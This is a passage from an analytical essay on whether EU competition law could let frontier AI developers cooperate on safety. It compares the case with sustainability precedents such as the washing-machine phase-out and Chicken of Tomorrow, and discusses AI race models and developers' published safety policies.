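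Schinkel's own definition requires that the company that invests gain too little to recover its costs and that its rivals benefit without paying. He finds it hard to think of even mildly convincing real examples. One candidate is a company whose green product gives consumers a taste for green products generally, which its rivals can then satisfy. But that company would become known as the green one, and Schinkel would expect this reputation to cover at least the company's costs. In the numbers above, he expects the first mover to keep more than 10.

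Schinkel also complained that the draft mentioned the term only once and did not define it. The Commission gives the marketing example in the final guidelines, but the example covers only half of his definition. It explains how the competitors benefit from the first company's spending, but not whether that company still makes a profit.

The more serious objection is that an agreement may reduce sustainability. If customers will pay something for a greener product, companies compete to offer one. Agreeing on how green to be removes that pressure. The companies can then settle on a modest standard, save the cost of a higher one and keep using their old technology for longer. Schinkel reports that his theoretical models give this result even with many competitors, with customers who will pay little or nothing extra for greener products, and with companies that have altruistic motives. *Green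 antitrust* (Schinkel and Treuren, 2021) concludes that the economic evidence so far favours more competition as the way to get companies to make an effort on sustainability.

Schinkel reports the surprising theoretical result that agreements to fix prices or quantities tend to increase sustainability, while agreements on sustainability alone do not. The likely reason is that companies with a price agreement still compete on sustainability, and have larger profits to compete for. He does not recommend such cartels, because he also finds that companies form them voluntarily only if consumers end up worse off.

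Schinkel doubts that the freedom to exceed a minimum standard, which the Commission treats as a safeguard, offers much protection. A company that exceeded the standard would force the others to respond, so all of them have a reason to stay at the minimum, and monitoring could help them do so. This is a problem for clauses 2 and 5 of the example agreement. Four developers might agree on weaker safeguards than they would have introduced to compete for cautious customers, and each would learn from the outside verification that none of the others was doing more.

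In at least one case, companies have cooperated to hold back cleaner technology. Galli and Santoni point out that the truck manufacturers the Commission fined for running a cartel in 2016 had colluded on prices, on the timing of new emission technologies, and on passing the costs of those technologies on to customers. The manufacturers did not present this as a sustainability agreement, but their collusion is good evidence that competitors may use cooperation to delay an expensive improvement.

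Supporters of cooperation accept that competition often works. An article published by CentroCompetencia, a competition law centre, says that companies should compete to make greener products where they can. But it argues that first movers may be at a short-term disadvantage, so that the greener product never appears or stays in a niche. Regulation would usually be better, but it may be slow, cover too few countries or fail for lack of political will. Oxera tries to reconcile the two sides by asking about spillovers, meaning the effects of one company's investment on others. Schinkel's definition also depends on spillovers, so the disagreement is partly about how often large spillovers occur.

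The objection is strongest against claims of free-riding, because a company that invests first usually gains something from it. It is weaker against claims about harm to outsiders. Schinkel accepts that competing companies often do too little for the environment because they do not pay for the damage they cause, but he predicts that they would do even less under the agreements they chose. In an actual case, an authority could check that prediction against the agreement itself. If the agreement required much more than any of the companies was doing or planning, the prediction would be wrong for that agreement. Schinkel's work is therefore a good reason to demand evidence of what the companies would otherwise have done, but a weaker reason to reject every agreement in advance.

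### Washing machines

The Commission has accepted that competitors may need to withdraw products together. In 1999 it exempted an agreement between members of CECED, the European association of household appliance makers, to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. The decision is a useful precedent, but it dates from the period of perfunctory checks that Bellis describes.

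The Commission discusses a similar but hypothetical agreement in Example 5 of the 2023 guidelines. EU law sorts washing machines into eight energy classes, from A to H. All the producers agree to phase out classes F to H, about 35% of sales, within two years. Customers who would have bought those machines pay at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers the difference in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and nearly all buyers do so within four years, while the more efficient machines last at least five.

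Before making the agreement, the producers had advertised efficient machines to customers. The advertising failed because, according to studies, many customers had trouble weighing future savings against a higher price in the shop. The Commission concludes that a less restrictive agreement, such as joint advertising or a label, could not have achieved the same result.

The argument is convincing because the companies had already tried a milder solution and could explain why it failed. Customers had the information and still found the choice difficult, so a better advertisement was unlikely to succeed. Every machine also carried a label already, so adding another would probably not have helped much.

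In Example 5, the Commission relies on the fact that customers misjudge their own interests, with cleaner air and water as an additional benefit. Free-riding has little to do with it, because all the producers already made some efficient machines and none was waiting for another to pay for a launch. A company that cites Example 5 to show that EU law accepts first-mover disadvantage is therefore relying on an example about a different problem.

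The Commission also invented the facts of its example and chose ones that suit its conclusion. It does not consider whether one large producer could have dropped the inefficient machines alone. In a real case, an opponent would raise that question and would probably add an objection that Schinkel makes about CECED. Cheap, inefficient machines put downward pressure on the prices of better ones, so when they all disappear together, even people who always meant to buy an efficient machine may pay more.

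Clause 2 of the example agreement is the closest equivalent to the washing-machine agreement in Example 5, since it keeps AI models with weak safeguards off the market. Example 5 is much less helpful for clause 4, because clause 4 restricts innovation directly, while the Commission says that the washing-machine producers can still compete on price and innovation.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on a new standard for chicken, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would have slightly more space and litter and would live a few days longer, and the supermarkets would stop selling ordinary chicken. The competitors claimed that they needed the agreement, but the Dutch competition authority objected, and the market then changed anyway.

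They had some evidence that half-measures did not work. *Transition from Conventional Broiler Meat to Meat from Production Concepts* (Saatkamp, Vissers and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the history from publications and interviews with four people involved. It describes an earlier attempt, the Volwaard chicken, which the main supermarkets introduced in 2008. This chicken came from a slower-growing breed with more room, and cost only a little more than ordinary chicken. It had limited success, mainly because the same shops also sold the cheaper chicken and most customers bought that.

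The Dutch competition authority, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), rejected the joint plan in January 2015. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* explains that customers were willing to pay for better animal welfare, but not for the small improvements in this plan. The agreement failed because consumers did not benefit overall. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing sustainability* (2015) likewise describes the analysis as depending on how much consumers valued the changes. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, also said he did not believe a joint arrangement to remove ordinary chicken was necessary, though he made that judgment while the market was still changing and before the outcome was known.

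The supermarkets soon provided some evidence for this. Albert Heijn, the largest chain, had already introduced its own "Dutch Chicken" in 2014. Jumbo followed with a "New Standard Chicken", and others did the same. By 2017 all fresh chicken in the shops met at least the Chicken of Tomorrow standard, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Animal welfare and the market*. The joint plan's target date was 2020, so the supermarkets met the standard about three years early without the plan.

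ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* (September 2020) reports that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan had required. The fast-growing breeds had almost disappeared, and the market share of chicken with an independent welfare label had nearly doubled between 2014 and 2018. By 2024, all fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from higher-welfare production, according to *Paving the way for higher welfare broiler breeds in the EU* (2024) by the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals.

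This seems to completely refute the claim that the supermarkets needed an agreement, since they did at least as well without one, and sooner. It also fits Schinkel's prediction that companies will agree on a lower standard than competition would produce.

Saatkamp and colleagues found, however, that removing the cheaper chicken at the same time as introducing the better one was among the decisive factors. The supermarkets were therefore right about the need for the restriction, but they did not have to impose it together. Albert Heijn could have stopped selling the cheaper chicken without an agreement. Its customers could still have gone to a competitor, but few people are likely to change supermarkets over the price of chicken.

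The supermarkets were also under pressure from the animal-rights group Wakker Dier, which began a campaign against the "plofkip", or exploding chicken, in 2012. It asked companies to stop using ordinary chicken, publicly shamed those that refused, and praised those that changed. A supermarket could therefore expect praise for moving early and shaming for moving late, which increased what a first mover could keep in the earlier calculation.

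The abandoned agreement may have helped as well. Poultry World's *Chicken of Tomorrow is here today* points out that the supermarkets' new chickens all fitted within the original joint concept. Albert Heijn acted in May 2014, about eight months before ACM announced its objection, so the plan was still active. Farmers, slaughterhouses and retailers had also worked together in 2013 on a cheaper alternative to the Volwaard chicken. Nobody can observe what the supermarkets would have done if they had never discussed a common standard. There is good evidence that they did not need a binding agreement to remove ordinary chicken, but much weaker evidence on whether they needed to discuss a common standard.

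ACM said that restrictions of competition can sometimes be needed to achieve sustainability goals, and it credited independent labels with much of the progress on chicken welfare. A label lets a company prove that its product is better without stopping rivals from selling something else.

### Electric equipment in ports

A more recent Commission case concerns cooperation that restricts competition much less. In December 2024 APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, asked for informal guidance on a plan to buy electric straddle and shuttle carriers together with other operators. These machines move containers around a port, and most of those in Europe run on diesel. CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions* (2025) reproduces the Commission's announcement of July 2025.

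The operators had been reluctant to switch because electric carriers cost considerably more and chargers from one supplier might not work with carriers from another. They therefore proposed to pool part of their orders and agree on minimum technical specifications. Larger and more predictable orders would reduce the cost, and common specifications would make the chargers compatible.

The Commission saw no concerns under Article 101, provided that the operators kept certain safeguards. These included leaving each operator free to buy carriers independently, capping the volume of pooled orders, and exchanging sensitive information only as far as the agreement strictly required.

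The Commission found no concern under Article 101, so the announcement contains no ruling on indispensability. The case is still informative because the need for cooperation is easy to see. One operator can decide to buy an electric carrier, but it cannot buy in the volume that several operators can together, and it would struggle to get competing suppliers to adopt a common charger. The first obstacle is the lack of scale that the Commission pointed to, and the second is compatibility. The operators did not have to claim that each was afraid to go first, and they did not promise to stop using diesel.

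The law firm A&L Goodbody's commentary *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) describes this as the first time the Commission applied the 2023 guidelines to a sustainability agreement. The firm suggests that companies in other sectors, including AI, might ask for similar guidance. They could, but such guidance is not binding, depends on the facts the companies supply, and in the port case lasts five years. The port guidance also took seven months, which could be too long if Amodei is right about how soon a serious attack might come.

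A decision on French wine from the same month comes closer to a finding of necessity. Galli and Santoni report that the Commission allowed producers in Occitanie to set indicative prices for organic and other environmentally certified wine. Inflation had raised the producers' costs, and the Commission found that indicative prices were the least restrictive way for them to keep meeting the standards. Higher costs therefore justified even a restriction on prices, but under a special rule for agriculture that has no equivalent for AI developers.

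Across these cases, the claim of necessity was most convincing where one company could not remove the obstacle by itself. A port operator could not create a common charger alone. A washing-machine producer could withdraw its own inefficient models, but customers comparing prices would still find a competitor's cheap machine in the same shop. A Dutch supermarket, however, could clear its own shelves, and when one did, the others followed.

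## Whether the AI race is a first-mover disadvantage

Albert Heijn could stop selling ordinary chicken without losing many shoppers. Frontier AI developers claim to be in the opposite position, because a developer that slowed down for safety would lose its place to rivals that did not. This is the race argument, and proposals to let developers cooperate usually depend on it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, for instance, uses it to argue for new safe harbours in American antitrust law. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

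1. Being ahead pays.
2. Safety work costs time or capability.
3. Rivals do not wait for a developer that slows down.
4. Much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on outsiders.
5. Each developer therefore does less safety work than all of them would prefer.

### The premises and their weak points

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists advantages of moving first, drawn from other industries. The first company to develop a technology can protect its lead with patents or secrecy, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. But latecomers can use the leader's research without paying for it, and they know more about what customers want and what regulators will demand. Some researchers argue that latecomers often do better overall. It may also be impossible to monopolise advanced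 AI, because rivals could steal it or discover it independently (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025).

However, if developers are in a race without a finish line, a moderate advantage from staying ahead is enough to make speed valuable, so the race argument does not depend on the winner taking everything. The argument fails at its first step if there is no such advantage. Askell and colleagues accept this, and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

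Safety work competes with capability work for chips, staff and time. But much of it also improves the product, since customers do not want a model that leaks their data or ignores their instructions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident. But developers neglect research into catastrophes that have not happened yet, according to the same paper, and such research does little for this year's sales. So developers could use the race argument to defend a common test of whether models help people make biological weapons, but hardly a common reliability standard.

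It is less clear that rivals would press ahead if one developer slowed down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A developer that acted alone would then lose less than it feared.

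If one AI developer slows down, its rivals might slow down only partly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each put half of their computing power into capability research. When one of them cuts this share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%.

There is also some experimental evidence that falling behind pushes competitors towards unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found this effect in pairs of people who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The participants were not companies. The data also did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that greater danger makes people more careful.

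AI can harm people who never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. But the race argument is usually about catastrophes, which would hurt the developer too. Askell and colleagues accept that a company will take such a disaster into account, but add that it may give it too little weight, partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth €100 billion caused €1,000 billion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

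Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and testing slows them down, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for companies in established industries. The race argument holds only while these forces are weaker for AI.

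### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) states an early version of the race argument mathematically. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

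A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. Reducing precautions can decide the race if *μ* is small, but if *μ* is large, differences in skill usually outweigh that point, so teams have little reason to reduce them.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, so all teams share one interest, avoiding disaster. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

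The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

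*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With four teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and a disaster is as likely as not. With two teams, each chooses complete safety. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster at *μ* = 2:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Four teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Four teams, *e* = 0.5 |
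|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger here because teams can see when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it reduces its precautions if the second team is close behind. At full enmity, a leader that is half a point ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.5.

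More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with four.

Competition law normally treats more competitors as an improvement, so a model in which more competitors usually increase the danger helps developers who want to cooperate. But reducing enmity works almost as well as removing competitors. Among four teams that know only their own capability, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 36%, while halving the number of teams lowers it to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Most of these would restrict competition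 less than a merger or a cap on capability.

### When a binding promise is needed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams cannot make promises. Suppose two developers each choose to go safe or fast. If both go safe, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 1. A safe developer facing a fast one gets 0. Whether a promise would help, and whether it has to be binding, then depends on what the fast one gets.

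Suppose it gets 4. Each cell shows developer A's result and then developer B's:

| | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Going fast now earns a developer 1 more whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 1, although both could have had 3 by going safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will go safe still does better by going fast. A binding commitment with a penalty of more than 1 for going fast would solve it, because each developer would then do better by going safe.

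Now suppose that the fast developer gets only 2:

| | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival goes safe or fast. Once each trusts the other to go safe, neither gains by switching, so they may need only a way to verify what the other is doing. But if both start out going fast, they can stay that way because neither gains by slowing down alone.

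Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much a developer must trust its rival for going safe to be the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the rival goes safe. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is 3*p* from going safe and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from going fast, so going safe is better if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from going fast is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from going safe.

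From this formula, they derive five things that make cooperation easier:

- more trust that the rival will cooperate (a higher *p*);
- a larger gain when both cooperate (the 3);
- a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone (the 0);
- a smaller gain for one that exploits a careful rival (the 4 or the 2);
- a worse result when neither cooperates (the 1).

An authority could use this list to look for less restrictive alternatives, because a binding promise is only one way to change the payoffs. For example, if customers rewarded careful developers enough to raise the payoff of 0 in the assurance game to 0.5, the trust required would fall from one half to one third.

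Repeated rounds can also encourage developers to go safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that goes fast once gains 1, but if its rival responds by going fast in every later round, the developer loses 2 each time. It may therefore go safe without a contract, provided that its rival would notice if it went fast and that enough rounds remain. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, in which case the threat of retaliation would no longer be an effective deterrent.

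### What the models of 2025 and 2026 change

Several newer models suggest that a larger catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple version. A developer that races alone wins a prize *W* if its AI is safe and suffers a loss *D* if it is not. If nobody races, nobody gains or loses anything. Racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That limit is 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 50% if the two are equal.

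The limit depends on whose loss *D* measures. A profit-maximising company can lose only what it has, which may be no more than it hopes to win, so its limit could be around 50% or higher. Its chief executive would also count the loss of his own life and his family's, so his limit could be far lower. The same danger could therefore put the company in a prisoner's dilemma but its chief executive in an assurance game.

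Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, appears to reach the opposite result, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. If the catastrophe would hit both players equally whichever deployed first, it does not affect a player's choice between deploying and waiting, and only the prize matters. But Tan assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will keep accelerating. In both payoff tables, too, going fast is the best response to a fast rival. Tan's result therefore shows how hard it would be to leave a race, not that developers would break a mutual pause.

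Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap. In their model, firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part.

Incentives may also differ between developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, but its reasoning partly applies to companies. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are almost level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but the other may still see a chance to overtake it. In an agreement among four developers, verification might be enough for the leader but not for the company in fourth place.

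*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most important newer model for the legal question. In the model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that capability does not get ahead of safety.

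The outcome depends on the risk and three other numbers. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The firms can sustain pacing if the risk is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Permanent racing is stable if the risk is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Both racing and pacing are stable when the risk is between the two limits, as in the assurance game.

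The lower limit is also the point at which pacing becomes more profitable for the firms than racing. So whenever both firms would gain from pacing, they can sustain it without a contract, because each can threaten to race if the other does. Below that limit, both earn more by racing and would have no commercial reason to sign an agreement, even if the public needed one. This makes it harder for developers to prove that a binding agreement is indispensable.

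However, this result requires firms to see each other's progress immediately, and developers have internal models that outsiders cannot see. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival learns about new capabilities, firms facing moderate risk can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

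Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes firms safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it made them more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what their rivals do. Frontier AI developers release one model after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to their rivals seems more realistic.

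In the example agreement, their result supports the common tests in clause 1 and the outside verification in clause 5 more than it supports the financial penalty. The developers might still need to agree to slow down, since racing can also be stable and neither would want to stop first. If they reached this understanding by talking to each other, it would be an agreement under Article 101(1) even without a penalty, but it would contain fewer restrictions to justify.

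### Evidence for one table or the other

The two tables differ in what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals were being careful. Evidence that developers are racing does not show which table fits, because both developers can end up going fast in either.

Past delays would be the most direct evidence. An authority could check whether, after one developer visibly held a model back, the others used the time to get ahead or became more careful too. It could also examine how many customers, contracts and researchers a developer gained by launching a few months early, and how many it kept after the others caught up. If the gains disappeared within weeks, exploiting a careful rival would be worth closer to 2 than to 4.

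Internal documents could show how likely the company's leaders thought a catastrophe was and whether this affected their plans. Their beliefs matter here even if they were wrong. The developers would also need evidence of how long a rival could accelerate before anyone noticed, because a long delay could justify verification even in an assurance game.

Each table may fit a different level of capability. A developer could easily decide that sales were worth the risk of releasing a model that might cause some fraud or give a bad medical answer. It might be glad to hold back a model that its own staff feared they could not control, if the other developers also waited. A safety agreement that applied only above a high capability threshold, as clause 3 does, would then mostly cover cases where verification might be enough.

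Developers who want binding penalties must therefore show that the danger is large, because otherwise the restriction has no benefit to justify it. They must also show that they would gain by going fast while their rivals were careful, which suggests that the danger does not worry them much. Both claims can be true if the danger is large for the public but tolerable for the company, so the argument depends on an externality.

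### Free-riding or externality

An AI developer that delays a model for ten weeks so an evaluator can check it loses its first-mover advantage. It does not have the copying problem that the Commission calls first-mover disadvantage, because the delay produces little that a rival can copy.

Published safety research is an exception. If a developer spends a year developing a method for detecting deception in AI models and then publishes it, every rival can use it for free. The free-riding calculation for sustainable products applies here, but again it could justify only an agreement to share the cost of the research. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes joint safety testing, incident sharing, pooled computing power and an agreed pause in development. Free-riding could help justify some of the shared research, but developers would need a different justification for the pause.

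Losing customers to a faster rival does not by itself establish a first-mover disadvantage, just as higher costs are not enough for a maker of green products. Gan's model helps explain why by separating two reasons for racing. One is competition for a commercial prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because each of three developers counts only a third of the danger its research adds.

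In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common limit on capability research that is best for them jointly, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. The chance would be 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, and 33% if the developers still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger from its own research.

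The two reasons for racing reinforce each other, so the share of the danger that the contest explains depends on which reason is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, that share is 65%, or 44% in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real risks. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would put half their computing power into capability research.

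Competition between AI developers is not in itself a market failure, even if it explains most of their speed. Article 101 exists to protect companies' rush to offer better products and win each other's customers, so a developer that told the Commission only that its rivals would overtake it would be describing a competitive market. The speed becomes a market failure because it adds to a danger that other people bear. The race argument therefore depends on this externality, which the Commission accepts as a possible reason for cooperation. Competition explains why one developer cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone.

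Gan also calculates that if one of the three developers slowed to the common limit by itself, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction if all three slowed to the limit. The benefit is clearly not substantially the same, so in this model acting alone is no real alternative to an agreement. Developers would still need evidence that the real market resembles the model.

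The Commission also accepts the ground that consumers misjudge a product, which applies here to some extent. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot assess. This ground could support minimum safeguards, as in clause 2, or publishing test results. It gives little support to clause 4, because a customer who knew exactly how dangerous a model was to other people might still buy it.

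### Where the comparison with sustainability breaks down

A washing-machine producer that sells only efficient models saves electricity even if its competitors change nothing, but a careful AI developer may achieve almost nothing if a careless one causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. Cooperation is therefore more necessary than in the environmental cases. An agreement is also more fragile, because one developer outside it could undo much of the benefit.

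The justification also lasts longer than the initial phase of a product launch. If the AI race has no end, developers could say every year that they still needed to restrain one another. An exemption for clause 4 would need a different end point, such as proof that safeguards had caught up.

The danger is also much harder to measure than the savings from an efficient washing machine. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk were between 5% and 10%, but the model reproduces the assumed race only if the risk at full speed is at least about 12%. Gan replies that the risk during a rapid takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, which is reasonable, but an opponent would point to the gap between the surveys and the model.

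For sustainable products, the Commission usually considers a common minimum standard enough, but it may not be enough in an AI race. In Gan's model, when all three developers must raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by also putting more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Limiting capability research while leaving the safety share at 5% lowers the chance to about 6%. This result is the best support in these models for clause 4, which is otherwise the hardest restriction to defend.

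In the same model, an alternative to a cap is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead and each would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Developers would have to show that these problems made publication impracticable or much less effective than a cap. They would also have to consider whether publication would restrict competition less than a cap, since a company has little reason to innovate if its rivals receive every discovery on the same day.

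## Whether developers' own safety policies are enough

An authority examining the example agreement would first ask why the four developers could not each act alone. A developer needs no exemption to test its own models, delay them or train them more slowly, because Article 101(1) covers only coordination between companies. If four separate policies would make the public about as safe in about the same time, the agreement is not indispensable.

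Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a unilateral safety policy, set without agreement with rivals, that states when the developer will test, safeguard, delay or withhold its models. The developers could therefore hardly argue that nobody has tried the unilateral approach.

### How the policies work

The policies share a basic design. A developer names a dangerous capability, tests whether its models have it, and promises stronger safeguards once they do. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for these capabilities "critical capability levels".

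OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

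The Critical level first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was developing, had critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

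Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four main thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plan next to its recommendations for the whole industry.

A competition authority would be interested in the gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for developers. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, whatever its rivals do. For automated research, it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". It recommends that developers of such AI show that even a state-backed team could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to fund ambitious security research,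 log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports, but it does not promise to achieve the result it recommends.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A party to the example agreement could not change its obligations so easily.

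### The clauses about rivals

OpenAI reserved the right to relax its policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, saying it "may adjust our requirements" if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

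The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one like it may add little risk, so OpenAI could lower its requirements and still argue that overall risk had barely changed. A third developer could then use the same argument. But OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so an authority could easily check whether it has made one.

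Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Under the original version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that approach with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the current version, Anthropic explains that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore says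 of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The promises to delay in the appendix apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automation. What it promises then depends on its rivals:

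| Rivals' position | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can argue that its own risk is contained | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has such a model without adequate safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

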